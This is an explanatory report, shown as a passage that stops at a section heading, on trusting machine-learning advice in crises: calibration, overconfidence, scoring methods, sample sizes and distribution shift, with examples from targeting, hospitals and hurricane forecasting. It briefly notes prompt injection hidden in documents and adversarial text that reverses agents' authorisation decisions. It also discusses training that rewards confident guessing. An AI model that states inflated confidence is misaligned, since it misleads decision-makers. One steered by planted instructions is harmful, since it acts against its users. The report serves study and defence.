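# Relying on machine-learning advice in a crisis: overconfidence, unfamiliar conditions and calibrated trust

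## What machine advice in a crisis is, and what it means for it to be overconfident

Machine advice in a crisis is any assessment, forecast or recommendation that software produces for people who must make a serious decision quickly. Such software is called a decision-support system because it informs a decision but leaves the choice to its users. Armed forces, hospitals, weather services and emergency agencies all use these systems. Most recent ones rely on machine learning, in which an algorithm extracts patterns from past cases instead of following rules that developers wrote by hand. The advice usually comes with a probability, or at least in a confident tone, and that confidence can be much higher than the advice's accuracy justifies.

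Here, a crisis means a situation with high stakes, little time, incomplete evidence and few precedents. Short deadlines make fast advice attractive, but the advice is less reliable because a system that learns from past cases has few to learn from. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of military decision-support systems, estimates that there are at most hundreds of recorded instances of an outcome such as an uprising, orders of magnitude fewer than the weather events available to a forecaster. In war, examples are scarce partly because adversaries hide their rarest and most valuable capabilities.

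### The advice now in use

Most machine advice does one of four things: it classifies what a sensor has picked up (such as whether a radar track is an airliner or a missile), forecasts an event, summarises a mass of intelligence, or ranks the courses of action open to a commander. Probasco and colleagues found that vendors often sell these functions together. A map of where enemy units are now and a forecast of where they will go next can therefore appear on the same screen and look equally reliable, even though the forecast deserves far less trust.

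In defence, the prominent current example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data for US commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users had doubled since January to more than 100,000. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That rate, about 340 targets a day, does not show whether analysts identified the targets correctly. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes advocates' claim that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy, and reports that no evidence supports it. Intelligence summaries carry a similar risk. The Straits Times (2026), in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, relayed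 a CNN report that a faulty assessment prepared with AI help brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese vessel.

Hospitals use machine advice to spot patients who are about to get worse. The Epic Deterioration Index, a score inside Epic's electronic health records, combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age to recalculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, it alerts a rapid response team, which decides what to do. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes an evaluation of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, in which mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alerts. The hospitals also trained staff and changed how alerts reached them, so the researchers credit the whole programme and not the score alone. The absence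 of an alert from this kind of score is weak reassurance, because the early warning scores in common use often detect fewer than a quarter of the events they are meant to detect, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*.

Probably the best-tested example comes from disaster response, where machine-learning models forecast hurricanes. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, adds that the same model was less accurate on the storm's strength than the US National Hurricane Center's blended forecast. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow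 Away the Competition*, found that the model's track forecasts for the season up to September were more accurate than the Center's official ones. Storms recur every year and their tracks are known within days, so hurricane forecasters can check a model's advice in a way that commanders and intelligence analysts rarely can.

The hurricane model and the hospital score also have narrow tasks, which makes them easier to test. A large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language, is not limited in this way. Probasco and colleagues reviewed early military products that offered something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, look up background, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. Testers can check some of those tasks, but users will try others, and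 they can't tell from a fluent answer whether that kind of question was tested. Language models can also state falsehoods confidently and give reasons that match the user's expectations rather than the process that produced the answer. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but as they become more capable, people will also ask them for a wider range of things.

### Confidence and accuracy

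Stated confidence is the probability a system gives, as a number or in words, that its answer is right. Three of its properties are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A system is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher, on average, than its accuracy. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level.

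Suppose a storm threatens 100 towns and four imaginary systems each predict whether each one will flood by morning. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 50% when confidence carries no information about which predictions are wrong, and 100% when every right prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one.

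| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 | 70% | none | 50% |
| B | 90% on 50 towns, 50% on the other 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 | 70% | none | 74% |
| C | 99% on all 100 | 90 | 99% | 9 points | 50% |
| D | 99% on 50 towns, 80% on the other 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 | 89.5% | 19.5 points | 74% |

System A is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless to an emergency manager with a few survey teams to send out, because thirty of its answers are wrong and nothing shows which ones. System B has the same accuracy and average confidence, but its user knows where to send the teams. A system would be even less informative than A if it gave every town the base rate, which is how often an event occurs in comparable situations, before anyone considers the present evidence. If 5% of towns flood in storms like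 this one, a forecast of 5% for every town is calibrated but gives no reason to evacuate one town before another.

System C is the most accurate of the four, but it is overconfident. Its stated probabilities imply one error in 100 answers, and it makes ten. Whether that matters depends on the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting. If the threshold for an evacuation is 95%, every "flood" answer from C exceeds it, but none should, assuming those answers are right as often as the rest. System D appears more overconfident than C but is easier to correct. Someone who has tested it can read its 99% as 90% and its 80% as 50%, which makes it equivalent to B.

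Real systems show both patterns. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open language models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families and found strong discrimination but poor calibration, much as in D. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found the worse pattern, in which discrimination is weak too. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by now an old model, got 296 of 554 placements (53%) right in a collaborative task, while its internal probabilities gave an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling those probabilities lowered average confidence to 53%, almost exactly matching accuracy. Discrimination barely changed, from 64% to 62%, a difference well within chance. Users can learn from such a correction how many answers to doubt, but it gives them little help in identifying which ones.

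Accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its actual chance of being right. Two models beat the human tester, and larger models generally did better, so overconfidence is not a fixed trait of the technology. But newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, which is a reason to test each version separately.

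Weak discrimination loses correct answers even when users handle it sensibly. One remedy is abstention, where a system declines to answer when it is too uncertain. If B abstains on its 50 low-confidence towns, its error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but it also withholds 25 right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) works through a similar case for language models, in which discrimination is 71% and cutting errors from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the valid answers. Published discrimination results on realistic factual questions cluster between 70% and 85%, so such losses are ordinary. In a crisis, someone must settle each unanswered question by hand, with little time.

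### Chance, model uncertainty and unfamiliar conditions

Even a perfect model leaves some doubt because of chance variation. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. You can toss it enough times to establish that heads comes up half the time and still not know how the next toss will land. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model itself is right for the case, beyond the chance variation it already represents. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of heads at 50%, one after watching ten thousand tosses and the other without ever having seen the coin. Only the second has reason to worry that the coin is bent, or much to learn from watching a few tosses.

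A single percentage does not show whether the doubt behind it comes from model uncertainty or from chance. The difference matters to someone short of time, because further evidence or another opinion can reduce model uncertainty but cannot remove chance. A commander who waits for certainty about an enemy's next move may still be waiting when the enemy makes it. Probasco and colleagues suggest that instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising, a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. That wording prompts a user to ask whether those cases resemble this one and how many there were, since 90% could mean nine cases out of ten or 900 out of 1,000.

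When a model is unsuited to a case, the usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained or tested on and those in which it is now used. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Good calibration doesn't prevent this problem, because calibration depends on the cases as well as the system. A system whose 80% answers were right 80% of the time in Houston can still give 80% as its confidence in Germany when far fewer of its answers are right, and its users will not always notice the decline. A crisis makes this kind of failure likely, because it is almost by definition an event with few precedents, which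 the training data hardly covers.

### Keeping the decision while handing over influence

Whoever supplies the advice affects which cases come up for decision, in what order, and what counts as the normal response. This is true even when a person makes the final decision, as organisations that adopt these systems usually stress and as is often the case. In the hospital study, the deterioration score only gave advice, but after its introduction the share of high-risk stays in which staff called a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, roughly one extra stay in eight. Deaths also fell in that study, but a wrong score would have influenced staff in the same way and sent critical-care staff to the wrong beds.

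Pace adds to the problem. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post account of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, with AI partly responsible for the tempo. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some of the targets beforehand. It does suggest how much staff time a force would need to review each recommendation properly. Policy can also reduce review while leaving a person nominally in charge. Probasco and colleagues cite reporting on Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems that describes extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards, including one account that says, "We didn't go through them one by one."

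People who make the final decision themselves can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is following a system's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem that the system failed to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. During Isaias, a forecaster who dismissed the DeepMind track because nobody could explain it would have directed the early warnings at the wrong stretch of coast. Hurricane specialists told Meszaros that the model's opacity does make them uneasy. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center take a middle course. They blend several proven models, interpret the result and smooth out abrupt swings between updates before telling the public anything.

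People who must rely on machine advice in a crisis therefore have to test the system well beforehand, checking whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy and how it performs in conditions unlike its training data. Once a crisis begins, they adjust the stated confidence for what the tests showed and for anything unusual about the present case. They then decide whether the adjusted figure justifies acting, waiting or setting the advice aside. When they pass the advice on to superiors, they include how uncertain it is. Afterwards, they compare all the advice, including what they rejected, with what happened, and use the result to decide how much to delegate next time.

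## Testing whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy

A calibration test starts with a set of cases with known answers, ideally ones that resemble the decisions the system will support. For each case, the tester records the system's answer and stated confidence, marks the answer right or wrong, and groups it with answers of similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%. The tester then plots each group as a point on a reliability diagram, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, show good calibration. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

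A language model has probably read about any well-known past crisis, so asking it to forecast how that crisis ended may only test its memory. Testers can avoid this problem by using cases that postdate the training data or questions about events that have not happened yet. When testers group answers by stated confidence, those given with exactly 100% confidence should have their own bin, because people in a hurry are most likely to act on them without checking. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten equal bins and an eleventh for these answers.

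### Scores, and what an average can hide

Testers usually reduce the diagram to one or more numbers:

- **Overconfidence** = average stated confidence − accuracy.
- **Expected calibration error** = the sum, over all bins, of (share of answers in the bin) × (gap between the bin's average confidence and its accuracy, ignoring the sign).
- **Brier score** = the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

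A badly calibrated system can score zero on overconfidence, because too much confidence on some answers cancels too little on others. Calibration error avoids this by ignoring the sign of each gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score, and a system that always states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

A low average can still hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose two systems, E and F, each identify 1,000 radar tracks. Both state 80% confidence on 800 tracks and 99.9% on the other 200, and both get 834 right. The table also gives the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what turned out to be true).

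| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 80% confidence | 640 of 800 | 634 of 800 |
| Right at 99.9% confidence | 194 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Overconfidence | 0.58 points | 0.58 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0.58 points | 0.62 points |
| Brier score | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| Log loss | 0.442 | 0.409 |

System E made six mistakes at 99.9% confidence, thirty times as many as that figure implies. If a crew fires without further checks on anything above 99%, those six tracks could be airliners. Yet E has the lower calibration error, because its near-certain answers make up only a fifth of the test and the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is only 2.9 points. The Brier score ranks the systems correctly but barely separates them, since no single mistake can add more than 1 to the total before averaging. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily: a mistake adds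 1.6 at 80% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinity at 100%. Testers should report the number of errors among the most confident answers alongside any score.

Real models differ in the same way. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested 12 language models, including Llama 3.3 and a mid-sized Mistral model, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These two had almost the same calibration error (68.1 and 68.8 points) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama gave many more of its wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence. Wu and colleagues devised a score in which the penalty for a mistake grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, while a system that always declined to answer would score zero. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports large negative values on the same score for AI agents, because common methods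 of estimating confidence gave near-maximum values on tasks the agents had failed.

The Brier score also improves on calibration error by taking discrimination into account. Of the imaginary flood systems A to D, both A and B have a calibration error of zero, but B has the better Brier score (0.17 against 0.21). The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it is not a pure measure of calibration. System C is overconfident by nine points but has the best Brier score of the four (0.098) because it is right most often. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103, although Gemini was more accurate (83% against 76%) and Claude had the smaller calibration error (6.9 points against 8.6). The human tester's calibration error was lower than any model's.

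### Where the number comes from

An image classifier's last step turns raw scores for the possible answers into probabilities that add up to 100%, and users see the highest one. A language model does the same calculation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, so a tester can look up the probability of the token "C" on a multiple-choice question. But that is the probability that "C" comes next in the text, which can differ a lot from the probability that C is the correct answer. If a model has just concluded in its written reasoning that the answer is C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however poor the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned to test token probabilities against accuracy but ran into this problem. They also could not get usable token probabilities for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

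Users of a language model more often see the confidence it writes in its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do." Consistent with this, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as people's tend to be, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Still, in the three models that allowed a comparison, written confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, though the problem with written reasoning makes this comparison rough.

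The wording of the request also affects the test result. When Wu and colleagues asked models for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and took the most likely one, Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, although its accuracy hardly changed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining. A test result therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt, and an emergency agency should test the exact prompt its staff will use.

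### Why training inflates confidence

Much of the overconfidence seems to arise late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text by reducing its log loss, which is lowest when its probabilities match real frequencies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if multiplying all of a model's higher probabilities by some factor would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, so a well-trained model should need little correction of this kind. They reproduce OpenAI's reliability diagrams for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration also worsened in six more recent open models after developers tuned them to follow instructions.

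A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. Many details that matter in a crisis, such as the name of a local commander, are probably of this kind. Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but developers measure progress in a way that discourages declining.

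Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair that contained made-up facts. Developers who compete on these benchmarks end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. For example, if the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

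This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not entirely why their stated confidence is too high. A model could guess, state 10% confidence, and lose no marks under that grading. Something else must raise the stated confidence, and human ratings are a plausible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer and so favours confident ones, right or wrong. It also points to fine-tuning, which often raises a model's highest probabilities and lowers the rest. Michael and colleagues also suggest that training on human preferences may be a cause, though their experiment did not test this.

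### What tests of language models have found

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions on general knowledge, science, logic, reading, spotting false answers and life expectancy. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended strongly on difficulty. Models were overconfident on law-school logic problems, where they averaged 59%, and almost all were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions.

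The life-expectancy questions isolate the hard-easy effect, a tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones that psychologists have documented in people since the 1970s. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables give the real probability. On the one-year margin, which is the hardest, models stated 34.2% on average when the real figure was 9.6%. On the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only loosely, so confidence may change too little.

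A system's measured overconfidence therefore depends on how hard the test was. A vendor can unintentionally make an overconfident system look cautious by testing it on easy cases, because easy cases with agreed answers are the simplest to collect. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's calibration error was 3.5 points on multiple-choice medical questions, 70.5 on SimpleQA and 73.8 on competition mathematics. The worst of these results are probably the most relevant to a crisis, where questions are usually hard and open-ended.

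Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, are better calibrated. On the life-expectancy questions, their average calibration error was 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the chat models, and their stated confidence followed the real probability much more closely (a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48). But in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse at predicting whether they would complete software tasks that took many steps, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Managing an evacuation plan over several hours is closer to the software test, because the agent has to judge its own progress, which is a different skill from judging a probability from a familiar kind of table.

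Testers can also detect overconfidence without knowing any answers, by checking whether a system's probabilities are consistent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between pairs of models and privately asked each model for its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they averaged 72.9% per side at the start and 83.3% by the last round, after each model had read the other's arguments. Even when models were told their chances were exactly 50%, their average estimate rose to 57% by the end. A crisis team could run a similar check by asking in separate sessions for the chance that a ceasefire will hold and the chance that it will collapse. A total far from 100% would be a clear warning, although a system could pass this check and still be poorly calibrated.

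All the models in those four experiments date from 2025 or earlier. There is less evidence on newer models, and results vary by developer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six laboratories. When the evidence was easy to find, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence on those averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right, which meant 21 errors instead of the roughly two expected at that confidence. The result was almost the same when the evidence was buried (98.4% average confidence, 81% right). On the same questions, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

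New models can also predict, to some extent, which problems they can't solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and estimate its chance on each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Discrimination was 71%, well above chance but far from reliable.

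### The record on world events

Forecasting tournaments come closest to testing calibration on the kind of question a government faces in a crisis. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so the answers cannot be in the training data. AI systems also look much better in these tournaments than in the tests above.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to −1.25 by spring 2026 and to −0.26 by the summer, which is statistically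 indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08. The near-tie came from a team of the best bots, so an agency that picks a system without checking its record should not expect the same results.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 about superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, and for the first time one ranked above their median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, from the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, disputes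 the claim of parity. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, and the large lead it cites for Metaculus's professional forecasters had disappeared by 2026. Its better argument is that the forecasts of systems that rely on market prices will swing whenever markets overreact to the news. It supports this with a single example, a question about the Federal Reserve on which superforecasters held steady and were right.

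These scores measure accuracy and calibration together. A team that gave 99% to things that did not happen would lose heavily, so a tie with professionals suggests that the bots are not wildly overconfident. The tie does not prove that they are well calibrated, because better information can make up for some excess confidence. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol's results probably has a lot to do with how developers build the bots. The leading ones search for current news and combine several models, and their developers compete on a score that penalizes misplaced certainty.

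It is unclear how far the results extend to crises. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but says nobody knows how quickly its performance declines on other kinds. One example is the conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens first. Commanders mostly ask conditional questions, such as whether an adversary will retaliate if they strike. Forecasts of this kind are hard to score, because nobody learns whether the forecast was right if the strike never happens.

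### Correcting the number

Once a test has shown how overconfident a system is, its owners can adjust the stated confidence without retraining the model. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant, T, before turning them into probabilities. T is greater than 1 for an overconfident system. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A stated 98% has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A stated 90% becomes 75%, and 50% does not change. The tester chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases, which the developers did not use for training, and then checks the result on another set of cases.

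On yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling changes neither the answers nor their ranking by confidence, so accuracy and discrimination stay the same. A T of about 2.65 would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence from 98.5% to its actual accuracy of 83%, but nearly all its answers would then share that figure, much like system A's. Temperature scaling also cannot correct a stated confidence of exactly 100%, because the odds are infinite and remain so at any T, so the tester must first cap such values below 100%.

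Wu and colleagues used a more flexible method, isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. On SimpleQA it cut Llama's calibration error from 68.1 points to 1.5 and GPT-4o mini's from 88.6 to 3.6. For the one model they checked, a fairly small set of cases gave most of the benefit. The models' scores on Wu and colleagues' own measure rose only to about zero, the score a system would get by declining every question. GPT-4o mini answered just 9% of these questions correctly, so accurate confidence figures would mostly lead users to ignore its answers. That is still a large improvement for anyone who would have believed the original figures. Any such correction assumes that the real cases resemble the held-out ones, and it can fail when conditions change.

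### How many cases a test needs

A perfect test result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after an error-free test is 3 divided by the number of trials. If the system makes one error, the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same limit.

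| Accuracy the tester wants to establish | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| at least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| at least 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

To check whether answers given at 99.9% confidence are right that often, a tester needs about 3,000 answers at that level, not counting answers at other levels such as 80%. Lower-confidence bins need fewer answers, but small ones still give imprecise results. If 16 of 20 answers in a bin are right, the margin of error on that 80% is about 18 points either way. With 100 answers it is 8 points, and with 400 it is 4. Calibration error is calculated from the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of sign, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated system whose answers fall into bins of 20 at around 80% confidence would show an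 error of about seven points. *ConfidenceBench* has only 200 questions, so gaps of a point or two between its leading models probably mean little.

Crises do not supply this many cases. Recorded international crises, like recorded uprisings, number only in the hundreds. Even if a developer set aside 300 of them for testing, leaving few for training, and the system got every one right, the result would not justify a stated confidence above about 99%. Even that figure assumes the cases are independent. Three hundred images of one flooded city share the same weather, camera and architecture, so a system that handles one well will probably handle most of them well, and the images amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials.

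Small tests are much better at exposing overconfidence than at ruling it out. If a system makes three mistakes in its first 20 answers at 99% confidence, the tester can stop there, because a calibrated system would make at least that many only about one time in a thousand. Passing 20 cases proves very little, and even a hospital or ministry with 100 relevant cases and no errors should treat any confidence above 97% as unproven. Testers can enlarge the sample with exercises, simulations and smaller incidents, which are far more common than crises. But these cases are usually easier and more orderly than a real emergency, so the hard-easy effect alone would make the system look better calibrated than it will be in a crisis.

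## Testing what happens when conditions differ from the training data

A calibration test describes how a system performs on cases like the ones in the test. Crises tend to produce other kinds of case, so testers also need to find out what happens to accuracy and stated confidence when conditions change. Distribution shift is a broad term, and it covers changes that affect advice in quite different ways:

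- New inputs. A model that learned to spot collapsed buildings in clear daylight photographs receives pictures taken through wildfire smoke.
- Changed frequencies. A triage model learned from winters in which 2% of feverish patients had a dangerous infection, and an epidemic raises that share to 30%.
- Changed relations between signs and outcomes. In most storms, the districts that make the most emergency calls have the most damage. In a storm that knocks out the phone network, the worst-hit districts make no calls at all.
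- Events after the training data end. A language model gives advice on a border dispute without any record that one of the governments fell last month. (An up-to-date model can fail in the same way if it draws on an outdated target list.)
- Deception. An enemy sets out inflatable tanks, or hides instructions in a document that a language model will probably process.

Changed frequencies are the easiest to handle, because anyone who knows the new frequency can adjust the model's probabilities. They can also make a system underconfident, as in the epidemic, where the triage model's probabilities of infection are too low. Changed relations are much harder to notice because each input looks normal. A district with no emergency calls looks the same in the data as one where nothing has happened.

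Deception differs from other unfamiliar conditions because someone is searching for inputs that make the system fail. A low average error rate gives little protection against an opponent who needs only one reliable trick. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) cites an attack on models that make routing and authorisation decisions inside AI agents. Adversarial text in the input systematically reversed those decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that insecure or poorly trained systems could give military leaders bad information and lead them to escalate a crisis unintentionally.

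### Why accuracy falls

Suppose a model learns to find collapsed buildings from photographs taken a day or two after earthquakes. By then, rescue vehicles are usually beside the ruins, so the model can score well by detecting vehicles. In the first hour after the next earthquake, when its advice would be most useful, no vehicles have arrived and the model labels the collapsed buildings as intact. Researchers call a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere a shortcut.

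In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its discrimination was 93% on new images from those systems and 82% on images from a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one training system and about 1% of those from the other, so the hospital system was a strong clue to pneumonia that had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. A network could identify which of the two systems an image came from almost perfectly.

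Ordinary tests don't expose a shortcut that also works in the test data, so they can't distinguish two models that rely on different patterns if both patterns work there. This problem is known as underspecification. One earthquake model might rely on detecting vehicles and another on detecting rubble, and each could score 90% on photographs that nearly always contain both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained several eye-disease detection models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models did about equally well on ordinary test images but diverged on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. So a system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions may change when a vendor retrains it, even if the training data and test score stay the same.

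In other cases, the training data contain nothing that would help. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes two experiments that isolate this cause by deleting data. A neural network reproduced a simple chaotic system almost perfectly after training on all of it, but did very poorly on any part that researchers had removed from the training data. A weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones struggled to forecast Category 5 storms.

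### Why confidence can stay high

It would matter less that accuracy falls if confidence always fell with it, but nothing in the usual calculation guarantees that. A two-class model adds up the evidence into a single number called a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. It then converts the logit to a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives 50%, which is the boundary between the two classes. A logit of 2 gives odds of about 7 to 1, or 88%. In the simplest models, the logit is proportional to the distance from the boundary, so an input three times as far from the boundary on the same side has a logit of 6, which gives odds of about 400 to 1, or 99.8%.

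If the training data stopped near the first input, it contained nothing like the second, yet the model's stated confidence is much higher for the second. The formula bases confidence on distance from the boundary and ignores distance from the training data. A faulty sensor that triples a reading can therefore turn a moderately confident diagnosis into a nearly certain one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that a common type of neural network behaves like this too. From almost any starting input, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves far enough out. Real inputs have limits (a pixel can only be so bright), so the proof does not mean that confidence rises in every unfamiliar case. Smoke might well lower it, so testers have to measure which happens.

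The percentage also barely changes near 100% when evidence is removed. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two clues lowers a model's logit from 4.5 to 2.8, but its output probability drops only from 98.9% to 94.3%. Someone in a hurry could easily read both probabilities as "almost certain", although the implied chance of error has grown about fivefold, from 1.1% to 5.7%.

Developers can train language models to state their confidence more accurately. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first figure was meant to match its success rate over many attempts at the same question, and the second to reflect whether that particular answer was right. On a set of maths problems, this cut calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single figure. The method also had the lowest calibration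 error on two unfamiliar question sets, one on advanced science and one on trivia. These results are encouraging, but a real emergency probably differs from an exercise much more than a trivia question differs from a maths problem.

### Record-breaking weather

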